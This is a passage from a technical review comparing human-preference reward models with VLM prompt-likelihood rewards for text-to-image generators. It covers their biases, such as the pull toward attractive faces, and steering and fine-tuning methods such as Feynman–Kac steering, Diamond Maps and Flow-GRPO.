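The benchmarks also favour prompt likelihood because they measure whether an image matches its prompt, whereas HPSv3 predicts which images people like. A fair comparison would also measure which generator's images people prefer.

### Whether larger VLMs help

Liu and colleagues expect their reward to improve automatically as better VLMs appear, and they support this by comparing two VLM sizes. When Z-Image was fine-tuned with the 32-billion-parameter VLM, its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 26.8 percentage points, compared with 18.3 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The model fine-tuned with the larger VLM also scored higher on GenEval (82 against 77) and DPG-Bench, but slightly lower on TIIF-Bench's short prompts.

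Part of this advantage may come from the captions. The larger VLM wrote both the training prompts and the test captions, so the smaller one was scoring text in another model's style.

Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of model sizes. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the GenEval score rose from 87.8 with 8 billion parameters to 88.3 with 30 billion, then fell to 86.8 with 235 billion. TIIF-Bench scores followed the same pattern. Going from about 8 to about 30 billion parameters helped in each study, though by different amounts, and only Huang and colleagues tested a larger model. The drop at 235 billion is between one and two points, which is not far above the changes produced by rescaling alone.

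Training seems to matter at least as much as size. Gemma3-12B scored 88.7 on GenEval before instruction tuning and 87.5 after it. On TIIF-Bench, the scores were 84.3 and 82.0 for short prompts and equal for long ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that pretraining is closer to captioning, which is all this reward requires. If so, a new VLM that is better at reasoning and conversation will not necessarily be a better reward model.

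### No human ratings of the images

Neither PromptEcho nor *Read It Back* reports human ratings of image quality, even in the appendices. The scores come from object detectors and other AI models. The generators probably did get better at following prompts, because several different scoring models agree and most of them were not used in training.

The scores don't measure whether the pictures became more or less attractive. Liu and colleagues instructed Gemini to disregard aesthetics and realism, so a generator could have won those comparisons with duller or less natural images. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not directly optimise for aesthetics or safety, and suggest combining it with rewards that do. PromptEcho's appendix shows images from before and after training, but for general prompts Liu and colleagues picked six examples from comparisons their model had won.

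## What each kind of reward can and cannot detect

Preference rewards and prompt likelihoods come from opposite comparisons. A voter compares two images for one prompt. A likelihood p(c|x) compares prompts for one image, because the probabilities of all possible prompts given that image must add up to 1. Something different cancels out of each comparison, which becomes clear if one splits the reward into three parts:

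r(x,c) = a(x) + g(c) + m(x,c)

Averaging the reward over many prompts gives the appearance term a(x), which depends only on the image. Averaging what remains over many images gives g(c), a constant for each prompt. The rest, m(x,c), measures how well the image matches the prompt.

### Appearance and match

When a voter chooses image x_w over image x_l, the gap between their rewards is

[a(x_w) − a(x_l)] + [m(x_w,c) − m(x_l,c)]

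The constant g(c) cancels, but appearance and match are added together, with weights that depend partly on the voters' instructions. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that Pick-a-Pic's users were asked to click the image they personally preferred. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes another dataset whose annotators ranked images by both match and quality, giving quality precedence.

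A network can predict many votes without the prompt. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer that receives only the image. It agreed with 65.0% of held-out Pick-a-Pic votes. Of two scorers that also receive the prompt, ImageReward agreed with about as many (64.6%) and PickScore with more (74.8%), so the prompt probably helps.

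A conditional-likelihood reward, log p(c|x), cannot include a separate term for appearance that raises an image's reward for every prompt. The probabilities of all prompts given an image must add up to 1, and adding 1 to log p(c|x) for every prompt would multiply each probability by about 2.7. Suppose two photographs show a dog in a red hat, one beautifully lit and one dull. If a VLM assigns the same probabilities to all descriptions of both, they get the same reward for every prompt.

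Appearance can still affect the reward indirectly. If the VLM gives a tenth of its probability for the dull photograph to descriptions that mention the dullness, the plain prompt "a dog in a red hat" loses about a tenth of its probability, and the reward falls by 0.11. But the reward also falls for a photograph so striking that the VLM tends to mention its beauty. The reward favours beauty reliably only if the prompt specifies it and the VLM can recognise it. Liu and colleagues list fine-grained photographic aesthetics among the areas where a VLM may lack the expertise to give a useful reward.

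Conditional-likelihood rewards are also weak at detecting content that the prompt only implies. Huang and colleagues give the example of "hot coffee", which suggests steam. Because the prompt doesn't mention steam, an image without it may lose little reward, though a human voter might well notice that the coffee looks cold.

### A test with the image fixed

In November 2026, Su and colleagues published a test of how well preference rewards judge whether an image matches its caption. They give a scorer an image x, a correct caption c_w and an incorrect caption c_l, and count a success if the reward r(x,c_w) is higher than r(x,c_l). Both scores are for the same image, so its attractiveness can't decide the result.

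The questions come from existing benchmarks. Winoground rearranges the same words or objects, SugarCrepe adds, replaces or swaps objects and attributes, and WhatsUp tests positions. CV-Bench covers relations and counting, and CountBench covers counting up to ten. Random guessing gets 50%. In the table, "human choices" is accuracy on ImageReward's test set. The table shows four of the eight groups of questions, but the visual average covers all eight.

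| Scorer | Human choices | Visual average | Winoground | Swapped attributes | Positions (WhatsUp) | Counting (CV-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 68.2 | 55.4 | 71.9 | 48.9 | 57.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 68.5 | 56.8 | 83.9 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 63.8 | 54.6 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 76.5 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
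| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probability of "Yes" | 56.6 | 89.4 | 83.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 70.5 |

The older scorers score close to chance on positions. HPSv3 does much better, but still far worse than the VLM in the last row, which had no preference training. Su and colleagues treat that VLM as HPSv3's base model. On their account, preference training raised accuracy on human choices from 56.6% to 66.8% and lowered visual understanding from 89.4% to 76.5%.

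The size of that loss is uncertain. Ma and colleagues say they built HPSv3 from the older Qwen2-VL-7B, so some of the gap may come from progress between the two VLMs. Su and colleagues' own training runs give a cleaner comparison. When they trained Qwen3-2B, a smaller VLM, on ImageReward's votes, its accuracy on human choices rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, but its visual average fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. The visual average of SmolVLM2, another small VLM, fell by almost as much, from 76.1% to 69.4%. The loss therefore looks real, though 7 points is a safer estimate for small models than HPSv3's 13.

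There is also a problem with the test itself. It compares scores across prompts, and votes leave the constant g(c) undetermined. Suppose a scorer gives these rewards:

| Prompt | Image of a black mug with red liquid | Image of a red mug with black liquid |
|---|---|---|
| "a black mug with red liquid" | 2 | 0 |
| "a red mug with black liquid" | 3 | 5 |

For each prompt, the right image scores 2 points higher than the wrong one, so the scorer would steer a generator correctly. But it fails the fixed-image test on the black mug, where the wrong caption scores 3 and the correct one scores 2. Subtracting 3 from every score in the second row would fix this without changing the prediction for any vote.

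Most of the incorrect captions differ from the correct ones by only a few words, so their constants are probably similar. The most likely exception is the part of SugarCrepe where the wrong caption is longer because it adds something to the correct one. HPSv3 gets 79.9% on that part and ImageReward gets 96.1%. A scorer that gave longer prompts higher scores could lose accuracy there even if it recognised everything in the image.

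### Three remedies that fell short

Su and colleagues first tried to protect the VLM's visual understanding during preference training. Their usual method retrains the last nine layers of Qwen3-2B's language network. They compared this with retraining only four layers and with LoRA, which trains small additions to the original weights without changing them. Both alternatives kept slightly more visual understanding but lost some accuracy on votes, and neither came close to the original VLM's visual understanding. Overfitting doesn't seem to explain the damage, since visual understanding was worse at earlier checkpoints than at later ones.

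They also tried weight merging, which averages the weights of the original and retrained networks. A merged network sometimes performs better than the average of the two networks' scores. The merged network beat that average on human votes, although the fully retrained network was still the most accurate. It fell below the average on visual understanding, particularly when the retrained network had only a small share in the merge.

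The third remedy, training the VLM's probability of "Yes" on the votes, kept more visual understanding but predicted votes less well.

### Pairs that share an image

Their successful remedy, CrossPairs, changes the data. Alongside ordinary votes, the network trains on pairs that consist of one image and two captions, with the correct caption as the winner. The Bradley–Terry loss stays the same, but the reward gap inside it is now

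r(x,c_w) − r(x,c_l) = [a(x) + g(c_w) + m(x,c_w)] − [a(x) + g(c_l) + m(x,c_l)]

= [g(c_w) − g(c_l)] + [m(x,c_w) − m(x,c_l)]

The appearance term a(x) occurs once with each sign and cancels, so changing it doesn't affect the loss. The network therefore can't lower the loss by learning what makes an image attractive and has to use the captions.

However, the terms in g(c) remain, so the network can use a different shortcut. If incorrect captions tend to sound odd, it can learn to reject odd captions without using the image. Some sources make this difficult. In ColorSwap, for example, each caption is correct for one image and incorrect for another. Reversing a spatial relation is riskier, because "the table is under the cup" sounds more natural than "the table is above the cup" whatever the picture shows.

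The training set combined 119,765 of ImageReward's pairs with 37,444 shared-image pairs. Su and colleagues made the shared-image pairs from existing datasets, without further annotation, by swapping attributes between rendered shapes, reversing relations such as left and right, and changing counts by one.

| Qwen3-2B | Human choices | Visual average | Winoground | Relations (CV-Bench) | Positions (WhatsUp) | Counting (CV-Bench) |
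|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, probability of "Yes" | 55.3 | 85.4 | 75.9 | 87.3 | 91.2 | 60.4 |
| Votes only | 66.3 | 78.4 | 66.8 | 78.9 | 73.2 | 59.0 |
| Votes and shared-image pairs | 66.3 | 85.3 | 71.6 | 74.5 | 92.2 | 71.7 |

The visual average returns almost exactly to its old level with no loss of accuracy on votes, but the mix of abilities changes. The counting score ends 11 points above the original VLM's, while the relations score ends 13 points below it and lower than with votes alone. Winoground recovers only about half its loss. So the method partly restores old abilities but also teaches new ones.

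Pairing accounts for less than half of the improvement. Training on the same visual material, presented as ordinary questions and answers, brought the visual average to 82.2%, though accuracy on human choices was a point lower. Pairing added another three points to the visual average.

The alignment questions in MJ-Bench, a benchmark for image judges, each show two images generated for the same prompt, with a human label for the better match. Adding the shared-image pairs raised accuracy on these questions from 62.4% to 68.0%, and from 66.1% to 75.0% on counting. Better values of g(c) can't explain this gain, because g(c) is the same for both images in a question.

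### Selection and fine-tuning with the repaired reward

The gains are modest when the reward only selects the best of n images. With 50 images per prompt from the fast generator SD-Turbo, the repaired reward's choices scored 64.5% on GenEval, compared with 62.4% for HPSv3's. With FLUX.1-Schnell, they scored 78.1%, and plain CLIP came second at 75.7%. With four images per prompt, the leads were within sampling noise. On BAGEL, the repaired reward was roughly level with HPSv3. The version trained on votes alone was usually only slightly worse at selection.

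The two versions differ much more clearly in fine-tuning than in selection, because training exploits a reward's errors more. Su and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with each reward on prompts from Pick-a-Pic. The model's GenEval score fell from about 46% after 10 iterations to about 39% after 50 with the votes-only reward, but rose to 61.5% with the repaired reward.

These runs deliberately started from poor images, using only ten denoising steps and no classifier-free guidance. Huang and colleagues measured about 80% for the same generator under other settings, before any fine-tuning. The experiment therefore compares the rewards well, but it doesn't establish how much the repaired reward would help a generator under normal settings.

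Fine-tuning doesn't seem to have made the images look worse. Their LAION aesthetic scores were within about 0.1 of those of images from generators trained with ImageReward or the votes-only reward, but Su and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the images.

### The pull of attractive faces

Shared-image pairs give no information about the appearance term a(x), so whatever the votes put into that term stays in the reward. For portraits, much of it seems to be facial attractiveness. Mannering and colleagues took 100 face photographs and used an editing network to vary 40 attributes, such as hair colour or age, one at a time. They scored the resulting 16,000 images with the caption "a photo of a face".

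Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores of four of the five preference rewards: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). It ranked fourth for ImageReward (0.30), perhaps because ImageReward's annotators had the instructions that emphasized personal taste least. It wasn't among the top five attributes for CLIP or the LAION aesthetic score.

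People show the same tendency. In a study with 47 participants, Mannering and colleagues presented sets of four faces as AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real ones, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when told to judge only image quality. The effect was stronger when they were told to rank by aesthetic preference.

The rewards therefore reproduce their voters' taste. It is debatable whether that is a mistake for a neutral caption such as "a photo of a face", but it clearly is one when the prompt asks for something else. Mannering and colleagues found that steering with preference rewards can override explicit requests for unattractive faces, which means that the gain in a(x) outweighs the loss in m(x,c). Su and colleagues saw a related failure after fine-tuning a generator with HPSv3. When the prompt asked for a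 flat vector logo on a white background, the generator produced a photorealistic portrait on a black one.

A prompt likelihood should do better here, because the word "unattractive" ought to be easier to predict from a face that fits it. But a VLM that almost never calls anyone unattractive would give the word a tiny probability for every face, and the differences between faces might mean little.

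### Whether rewards undervalue detail

Ba and colleagues argue that preference rewards built on CLIP and BLIP undervalue richly detailed images. They had language models expand short prompts into detailed ones, generated images from both versions, and scored all the images against the short prompts. For all six generators, the images from detailed prompts got lower average scores from CLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore.

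Their explanation starts from how much information the image and the prompt share, written I(x;c). The image also contains information beyond the prompt, I(x|c), and the prompt contains I(c) in total. They propose that CLIP's similarity behaves like

I(x;c) / √( I(c) · [I(x;c) + I(x|c)] )

Suppose the prompt contains 10 units of information. A plain image that shares 8 of them and adds 10 of its own scores 8/√(10 × 18) = 0.60. A richer image that shares 9 and adds 30 scores 9/√(10 × 39) = 0.46. The richer image covers more of the prompt but gets the lower score.

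Ba and colleagues state this formula without deriving it, so it should be read as a hypothesis. A true likelihood would have a similar bias, but for a different reason. A VLM might give the caption "a dog" a probability of 0.4 for a dog on a white background and 0.05 for a dog in a crowded market, where there is much more to mention. The reward is then 2.1 lower for the market picture. This difference is correct as an inference about which picture someone was describing, but it may not be a correct guide to which picture a user would like. The bias should be smaller for long prompts, since they already mention most of the detail.

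To avoid the penalty, the team trains two scores. The ICT ("image-contained text") score learns from labels based on CLIP similarity with a cap of 1, so that extra detail is not penalized once the image contains the prompt's content. The HP ("high preference") score comes from the scorer that receives only the image. The combined reward is the product of the two scores, so its logarithm is the sum of a match term and an appearance term, much like m(x,c) + a(x).

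The evidence that existing rewards undervalue detail is weaker than presented. PickScore's average for SD3.5-Turbo fell only from 22.034 to 22.012. For a gap that small, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people would choose the plainer image about 50.5% of the time. For the largest drop among the five newer generators, it predicts about 53%.

The main accuracy test has a more serious problem. It uses sets of three images: one a Pick-a-Pic voter rejected, one the voter chose, and one the team generated from a detailed version of the prompt.

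| Scorer | Ranks the chosen image above the rejected one | Ranks the detailed image above the chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| ICT | 64.7% | 100% |
| HP | 65.0% | 100% |
| ICT × HP | 66.4% | 100% |

Only the first column contains human votes, and PickScore leads the combined score there by more than eight points. In the second column, the team assumed that the detailed image was better and trained its scores on that assumption. All the detailed images came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, so a score of 100% may mean the network has learned to recognise that generator's images. The combined score's overall lead of nearly 10 points over PickScore comes entirely from comparisons with these images. PickScore ranks the detailed image higher three times in four, so a strong bias against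 detail seems unlikely.

Scoring content and appearance separately seems useful for training a generator, even though the combined score predicts votes less accurately than PickScore does. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts from the original SD3.5-Large-Turbo and from versions fine-tuned with each reward. The version trained on the combined score beat the original in 67% of comparisons and beat the PickScore version in 71%. The version trained on HP alone beat them in 71% and 62% of comparisons, respectively, and the version trained on ICT alone beat the original in 56%. On GenEval, the original scored 0.69, the ICT version 0.71, the combined version 0.70 and the PickScore version 0.66.

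### Neither half is enough

A reward for content alone can damage appearance. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* reports runs that trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on only one kind of reward. One run used a preference reward based on about five million votes. The other used the share of yes-or-no questions about the prompt's content that a VLM answered "yes". This checklist score isn't a likelihood, but like a conditional-likelihood reward, it measures content and not beauty.

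With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the preference-only generator beat the original in 50.7% of comparisons, and the checklist-only generator did so in 36.6%. The preference-only generator drifted toward generic decoration and sometimes left out requested content, while the checklist-only generator lost detail and some of the style and scenery in the prompt. Even five million preference votes apparently provide little information about whether an image contains every requested object.

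When the team used both kinds of reward together, training the preference reward on more votes still helped. The win rate over the original generator rose from 53.7% with 10,000 votes to 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with 5.6 million. Most of the benefit came from the first 100,000 votes, though the team ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be chance.

A likelihood reward doesn't require collecting votes, but it depends heavily on the VLM's visual accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which did well on positions, chose the correct count in CV-Bench only 70.5% of the time. If a VLM can't tell four stop signs from five, the word "four" adds almost nothing to the reward.

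| | Preference reward | Prompt likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Data cost | Large sets of votes, from 137,000 pairs for ImageReward to millions for recent rewards, plus training | No votes or reward training, but each image needs a pass through a large pretrained VLM |
| Coverage of taste | Broad, but averaged over voters and including their biases, such as the pull of attractive faces | Little, unless the prompt names the quality and the VLM recognises it |
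| Coverage of prompt content | Uneven, and often weak on positions and counts; shared-image pairs help | Every word of the prompt counts, but implied content may not, and small errors can get lost in long prompts |
| Comparability across prompts | Poor, because votes leave a constant for each prompt undetermined | Poor, because some prompts are easier to predict than others; subtracting an estimate of log p(c) helps |
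| Natural strength | None; the experimenter chooses λ | λ = 1 for the full log-likelihood, if the VLM's probabilities are correct and the base model has not used the prompt; dividing by length removes this |
| Dependence on the scoring model's blind spots | High; preference training can also weaken abilities that the VLM had before | High; the reward cannot register differences that the VLM misses |

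## How steering methods use the reward

A reward scores finished images, but a generator determines the layout and much of the content while the image is still mostly noise. A method that applies the reward at the end can only keep or discard the image. To intervene earlier, a method has to estimate the finished image's reward from the unfinished one.

### The value of an unfinished image

Many finished images x could follow from a noisy image x_t. The value function averages over these possible endings:

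V(x_t) = log E[exp(λr(x,c)) | x_t]

This is the right average because of what noise does to the tilted distribution. Adding noise to tilted samples gives x_t the probability

Σ p_λ(x)·p(x_t|x) = (1/Z) Σ p(x)·exp(λr(x,c))·p(x_t|x) = p(x_t)·exp(V(x_t)) / Z

So the tilt multiplies the odds of a noisy image by exp(V), just as it multiplies the odds of a finished image by exp(λr).

Suppose a noisy image leads to a reward of 0 or 4 with equal chance. Its average reward is 2, but at λ = 1 the average of exp(r) is (1 + 54.6)/2 = 27.8, so its value V is log 27.8 = 3.3. A correct sampler should therefore favour it over a noisy image that always leads to a reward of 3, which has a higher average reward but a lower value. The first image's value in reward units, V/λ, rises with the strength λ, from 2.2 at λ = 0.1 to 3.3 at λ = 1 and 3.9 at λ = 10.

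The most common shortcut is to score the denoised estimate, which every network evaluation already produces. This estimate is the average of the possible final outputs, and it may not look like any of them. If a dog is equally likely to end up facing left or right, the average shows a dog with two faint heads, which could score 0 even if both final outputs would score 4. *Diamond Maps* calls this approximation highly biased.

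A more faithful estimate samples N endings and takes the log of their average exp(λr). It converges to the value as N grows, but is too low on average when N is small. For the gamble above, it averages 2.0 with one ending, 2.7 with two and 3.1 with four.

A network can also learn the value in advance. Singhal and colleagues describe how to do this for any reward by training the network to predict exp(r) from noisy copies of real images, then taking the logarithm of its output. This is particularly simple for a conditional-likelihood reward at λ = 1, because the value is then log p(c|x_t), which an ordinary classifier trained on noisy images already provides.

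In a test that steered an unconditional ImageNet generator toward chosen classes, using a classifier trained on noisy images gave finished pictures with an average probability of 0.88 for the requested class. Scoring the denoised estimate with an ordinary classifier gave averages of 0.59 to 0.65.

Once a method has an estimate of the value, it can change the denoising steps. Let m be the average ending. The unsteered velocity is (x_t − m)/t, so each step heads toward m. Exact steering replaces m with m_λ, the average ending weighted by exp(λr):

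steered velocity = (x_t − m_λ)/t = v − [t/(1 − t)]·∇V(x_t)

For a pixel that could end at −1 with reward 0 or at 1 with reward 4, m is 0 and m_λ is 0.96 at λ = 1. The two forms of the equation suggest two kinds of algorithm. One differentiates the reward to get ∇V, and the other uses only reward values to weight the endings.

### Best-of-n

The simplest method generates n images without changing the denoising steps, scores them and returns the best. This takes n times the compute of a single image and only requires the reward to rank images correctly. If no two images tie, an image that scores higher than a fraction u of the base model's outputs becomes n·u^(n−1) times as likely to appear, regardless of the gaps between scores. The KL divergence from the base model is log n − (n−1)/n, or 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The number of samples therefore controls how far the outputs move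 from the base model, as λ does.

A soft version picks one of the n images at random with probability proportional to exp(λr). Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) prove in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* that its output converges to the tilted distribution as n grows. Their guarantee requires n to be at least on the order of exp(2λR)·log n, where R is the range of the reward. For R = 4, the exponential is about 3,000 at λ = 1 and about 10³⁵ at λ = 10. Fewer samples may be enough in practice, but the bound suggests how quickly selecting among finished images becomes impractical as λ grows.

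By the same argument, soft selection from a prompted generator with a conditional-likelihood reward converges to p(x|c)·p(c|x)^λ. Classifier-free guidance is supposed to produce this distribution but doesn't.

### Gradients through the denoised estimate

Gradient guidance scores the denoised estimate with the reward at each step, differentiates that score with respect to the noisy image, and uses the gradient to shift the velocity. The reward has to be differentiable, and its scale determines the size of the shift.

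The backward pass through both the reward model and the generator takes the most computation. In Singhal and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward, guidance increased the time per image from 2.4 to 20 seconds. The ImageReward score rose from 0.19 to 0.67, but the GenEval score rose only from 44 to 45.

### Feynman–Kac steering

Singhal and colleagues instead run several images side by side and replace the weak ones along the way. Their method, Feynman–Kac steering, works as follows:

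1. Start k images, called particles, from independent noise.
2. At a few chosen steps, score each particle's denoised estimate.
3. Draw k particles from the current ones, with replacement, with probability proportional to exp(λ × the change in score since the last check).
4. Continue denoising, and return the best particle or all of them.

The changes in score add up to the final reward r, so the product of the weights is exp(λr). As the number of particles k grows, their distribution approaches the tilted distribution, even if the intermediate scores are poor estimates of the value. Poorer estimates require more particles.

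For images, the team got better results with weights based on a particle's highest score so far, with a correction at the last step, than with weights based on changes in score. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 with four particles, the highest-score version averaged 61.6 on GenEval, against 57.8 for the other, but it also made the particles more alike.

The experiments used λ = 10, which makes resampling strongly favor high-scoring particles. If four particles score 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 at the first check, their chances of being picked in each draw are about 0.02%, 0.5%, 27% and 73%. Typically only one or two of the four survive. The table shows GenEval scores with ImageReward as the reward.

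| Generator | One sample | Fine-tuned with DPO | Best of 4 | Feynman–Kac, 4 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 44.8 | 46.7 | 52.4 | 54.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51.0 | not tested | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| SDXL | 55.7 | 58.1 | 63.5 | 64.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from having four images to choose from. Resampling adds another one or two points. Steering also improves fine-tuned models, and raised the DPO version of SDXL to 67.6.

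Copies of a particle become different images only if the sampler adds fresh noise. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* compares resampling with and without this noise on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using four particles. With the noisy DDPM sampler, resampling reached an ImageReward score of 0.83, against 0.74 for best-of-4. With DDIM, which normally adds no noise, resampling scored 0.64 and best-of-4 scored 0.68.

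### Sampling the possible endings quickly

Estimating the value from sampled endings normally requires a separate run of the generator for each ending. Two methods from 2026 instead produce an ending in one network evaluation.

*Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* trains a network to generate clean images compatible with a noisy image x_t. Each training example consists of two copies of a clean image with independent noise added, one of which serves as x_t. The network learns to denoise the other copy given x_t. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise in place of that other copy. A second training loss compresses generation into a single step. Different starting noise gives different clean images for the same x_t, whereas an ordinary one-step generator always maps x_t to the same image.

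An existing generator can also supply the training targets, if the two noisy copies are combined into one reading as in semantic noising.

At each steering step, the method draws N endings and estimates the gradient of the value as

∇V ≈ Σ w_i·λ∇r(x_i,c), with weights w_i proportional to exp(λr(x_i,c))

where the gradients are taken with respect to x_t. If two endings have rewards of 0 and 4, their weights at λ = 1 are 0.02 and 0.98. The error shrinks as N and the number of steps grow, but the constant in the proof grows exponentially with the size of the image, so the theory doesn't say how many endings are enough for a real picture.

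In a test on handwritten digits, the reward was the log-probability of a weighted mixture of digits, so exact steering would reproduce the chosen proportions. Guidance through the denoised estimate produced far too many of the most common digit. The new method came closer to the chosen proportions as N increased.

On ImageNet, the team steered pictures of tabby cats with ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2. With one ending per step, the method got higher rewards than the best of 1,000 samples while using less than a hundredth of the network evaluations. Scores from rewards not used for steering didn't fall, and often rose. The result is striking, though the main comparison covers only one class and one prompt. It is also a little odd, because a single ending always gets a weight of 1, so the method was following the gradient of the average reward rather than that of the value.

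The paper also tests a version that needs no reward gradients and estimates m_λ by averaging the endings themselves. This version did well on a two-dimensional problem but was consistently worse than a simple search on ImageNet. The stochastic network also produces slightly worse samples than the deterministic model it started from, with an FID of 1.97 for its four-step samples compared with 1.51 for the deterministic model.

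*Diamond Maps* independently develops almost the same design and adds a version for existing fast generators. This version adds noise to x_t, and the generator jumps from there to a finished image. Repeating this with new noise produces varied images, but not in the right proportions. The weights therefore include the log-likelihood of x_t as a noisy version of the proposed image, plus further correction terms.

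The corrections were hard to use at high resolution because they grow with the number of dimensions and outweigh the reward. So the team weighted the endings by reward alone and rescaled each part of the gradient to the same length. This may be a sensible way to get better pictures, but the result is no longer the exact tilt, and λ no longer has its original meaning.

The reward in these experiments combined ImageReward, HPSv2, PickScore and CLIP. For a fast version of FLUX.1-dev, the method used 25 denoising steps and guided 10 of them with 64 endings each. Each ending took two evaluations, so one picture took 25 + 2 × 10 × 64 = 1,305 evaluations.

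| Generator and method | GenEval | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Fast FLUX, no steering | 57 | 11 |
| Fast FLUX, best-of-n | 75 | 703 |
| Fast FLUX, Diamond Maps | 79 | 483 |
| SANA-Sprint, no steering | 70 | 0.2 |
| SANA-Sprint, best-of-n | 79 | 15 |
| SANA-Sprint, Diamond Maps | 83 | 10 |
| Qwen-Image, no steering | 87 | 35 |

Diamond Maps beats best-of-n on both generators in less time. But even without steering, Qwen-Image scores higher than either steered generator, so switching generators may help more than steering for someone who just wants images that follow the prompt.

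### Guiding with the best of n

Best-of-N Guidance avoids the extra endings. It denoises N images in parallel. At each step within a chosen window, it finds the image whose denoised estimate has the highest reward and steers the others toward that estimate. That image is denoised as usual, and a different one can have the highest reward at the next step.

*Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* shows that the weighted average m_λ reduces to this as λ goes to infinity, if the denoised estimates of all N images serve as the candidate endings. In this limit, only the ranking matters, and the term that measures whether a candidate is a plausible ending for the particular noisy image disappears. An image can therefore be pulled toward a picture it would never have become. The size of the guidance and the length of the window restrain this pull.

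The table averages over all four images made for each GenEval prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5. ImageReward was the reward throughout.

| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | Seconds for four images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.00 | 42.6 | 7.1 |
| Best 4 of 5 | 0.18 | 45.3 | 8.8 |
| Universal Guidance (reward gradients) | 0.33 | 35.5 | 58.4 |
| DATE (reward gradients) | 0.36 | 43.8 | 32.9 |
| LiDAR (samples made in advance) | 0.38 | 47.8 | 13.4 |
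| Best-of-N Guidance | 0.51 | 51.1 | 8.1 |

Universal Guidance raised the reward but made prompt-following much worse. Its gradients apparently changed the images in ways that raised ImageReward's output without improving their match to the prompt. Methods that only compare candidates are less likely to do this because they don't adjust pixels to raise the reward.

The advantage is smaller for users who want only one image. With SDXL and DDIM, the best of four guided images scored 60.6 on GenEval, slightly below the 61.3 for ordinary best-of-4. With FLUX.1-dev, the guided images scored slightly higher, at 70.0 compared with 69.6. The window also needs tuning for each generator. If it opens too early, the denoised estimates are too vague to rank, and if it opens too late, the layout is already fixed.

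### Backpropagating the reward into the network

Fine-tuning pays the cost of steering once, during training. The most direct approach treats the whole sampler as a differentiable function. It generates an image x from noise and the network's weights θ, computes the reward, and moves the weights uphill:

θ ← θ + η·∇_θ r(x(θ),c)

where η is a small step size. Storing every denoising step for the backward pass takes a lot of memory, so methods such as DRaFT can limit the backward pass to the last few steps. The ImageReward team's method, ReFL, stops at a random late step and scores the denoised estimate there.

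Fine-tuning the generator directly on the reward requires reward gradients, as guidance does, and gives the network many more chances to exploit them. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* notes that methods that only maximise the reward, such as DRaFT, often produce less varied outputs.

### Policy gradients

A policy gradient needs only the reward's value. DDPO, which Black and colleagues proposed in 2023, treats each denoising step as a random action. It makes the steps that led to high rewards more likely:

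change in θ ∝ r(x,c) × Σ ∇_θ log p_θ(x_next | x_now, c)

In Singhal and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 43.7 on GenEval after DDPO training for prompt match, compared with 44.1 before it. Picking the best of four images from the original model raised the score to 54.6. The DDPO result comes from one early checkpoint, and later algorithms do much better.

Flow-GRPO, from 2025, applies the idea to flow-matching generators. Their usual sampler is deterministic, so the steps have no probabilities to adjust. Flow-GRPO adds noise at each step and corrects the velocity so that the distribution at each noise level stays the same. It then generates a group of images for one prompt and gives each an advantage:

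A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update multiplies A_i by the ratio of each step's probability under the new and old weights. It clips this ratio to prevent large changes and subtracts a KL penalty with weight β.

Each step is Gaussian, so its log-probability falls with the squared distance between the step the sampler took and the one the network predicted. A positive advantage pulls the prediction toward the sampled step, including its random noise. Every step in generating an image also gets the same advantage, although a feature that raised the reward, such as a hat on a dog, may have come from only one of them. The method has to average out both the noise and the misassigned credit over many images.

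### Training on re-noised samples

DiffusionNFT and Advantage Weighted Matching mix the finished image x with fresh noise ε and return to the flow-matching loss, in which the network predicts ε − x. They don't use the path the sampler took to reach the image, so they don't need to store it and can use any sampler, including a deterministic one.

In its plainest form, Advantage Weighted Matching minimises

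A_i·‖v_θ(x_t,t,c) − (ε − x_i)‖²

If every advantage were 1, this would be ordinary training on the generator's own images. A negative advantage pushes the network away from an image. The network could keep lowering that part of the loss without limit, so the algorithm also has to restrict the updates.

DiffusionNFT avoids the negative weights. It converts each reward to a number q between 0 and 1, with a typical image for the prompt at 1/2. It also defines two velocities, one on each side of the old network's prediction:

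v⁺ = v_old + b(v_θ − v_old) and v⁻ = v_old − b(v_θ − v_old)

The loss is q‖v⁺ − (ε − x)‖² + (1 − q)‖v⁻ − (ε − x)‖². The first term fits v⁺ to good images, which moves the new network toward them, while the second fits v⁻ to bad images, which moves the new network away from them.

Setting the derivative to zero shows what the network learns. If the old network predicts the average of its own samples correctly, the new denoised estimate is

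old estimate + (2/b)·Cov(q, x | x_t)

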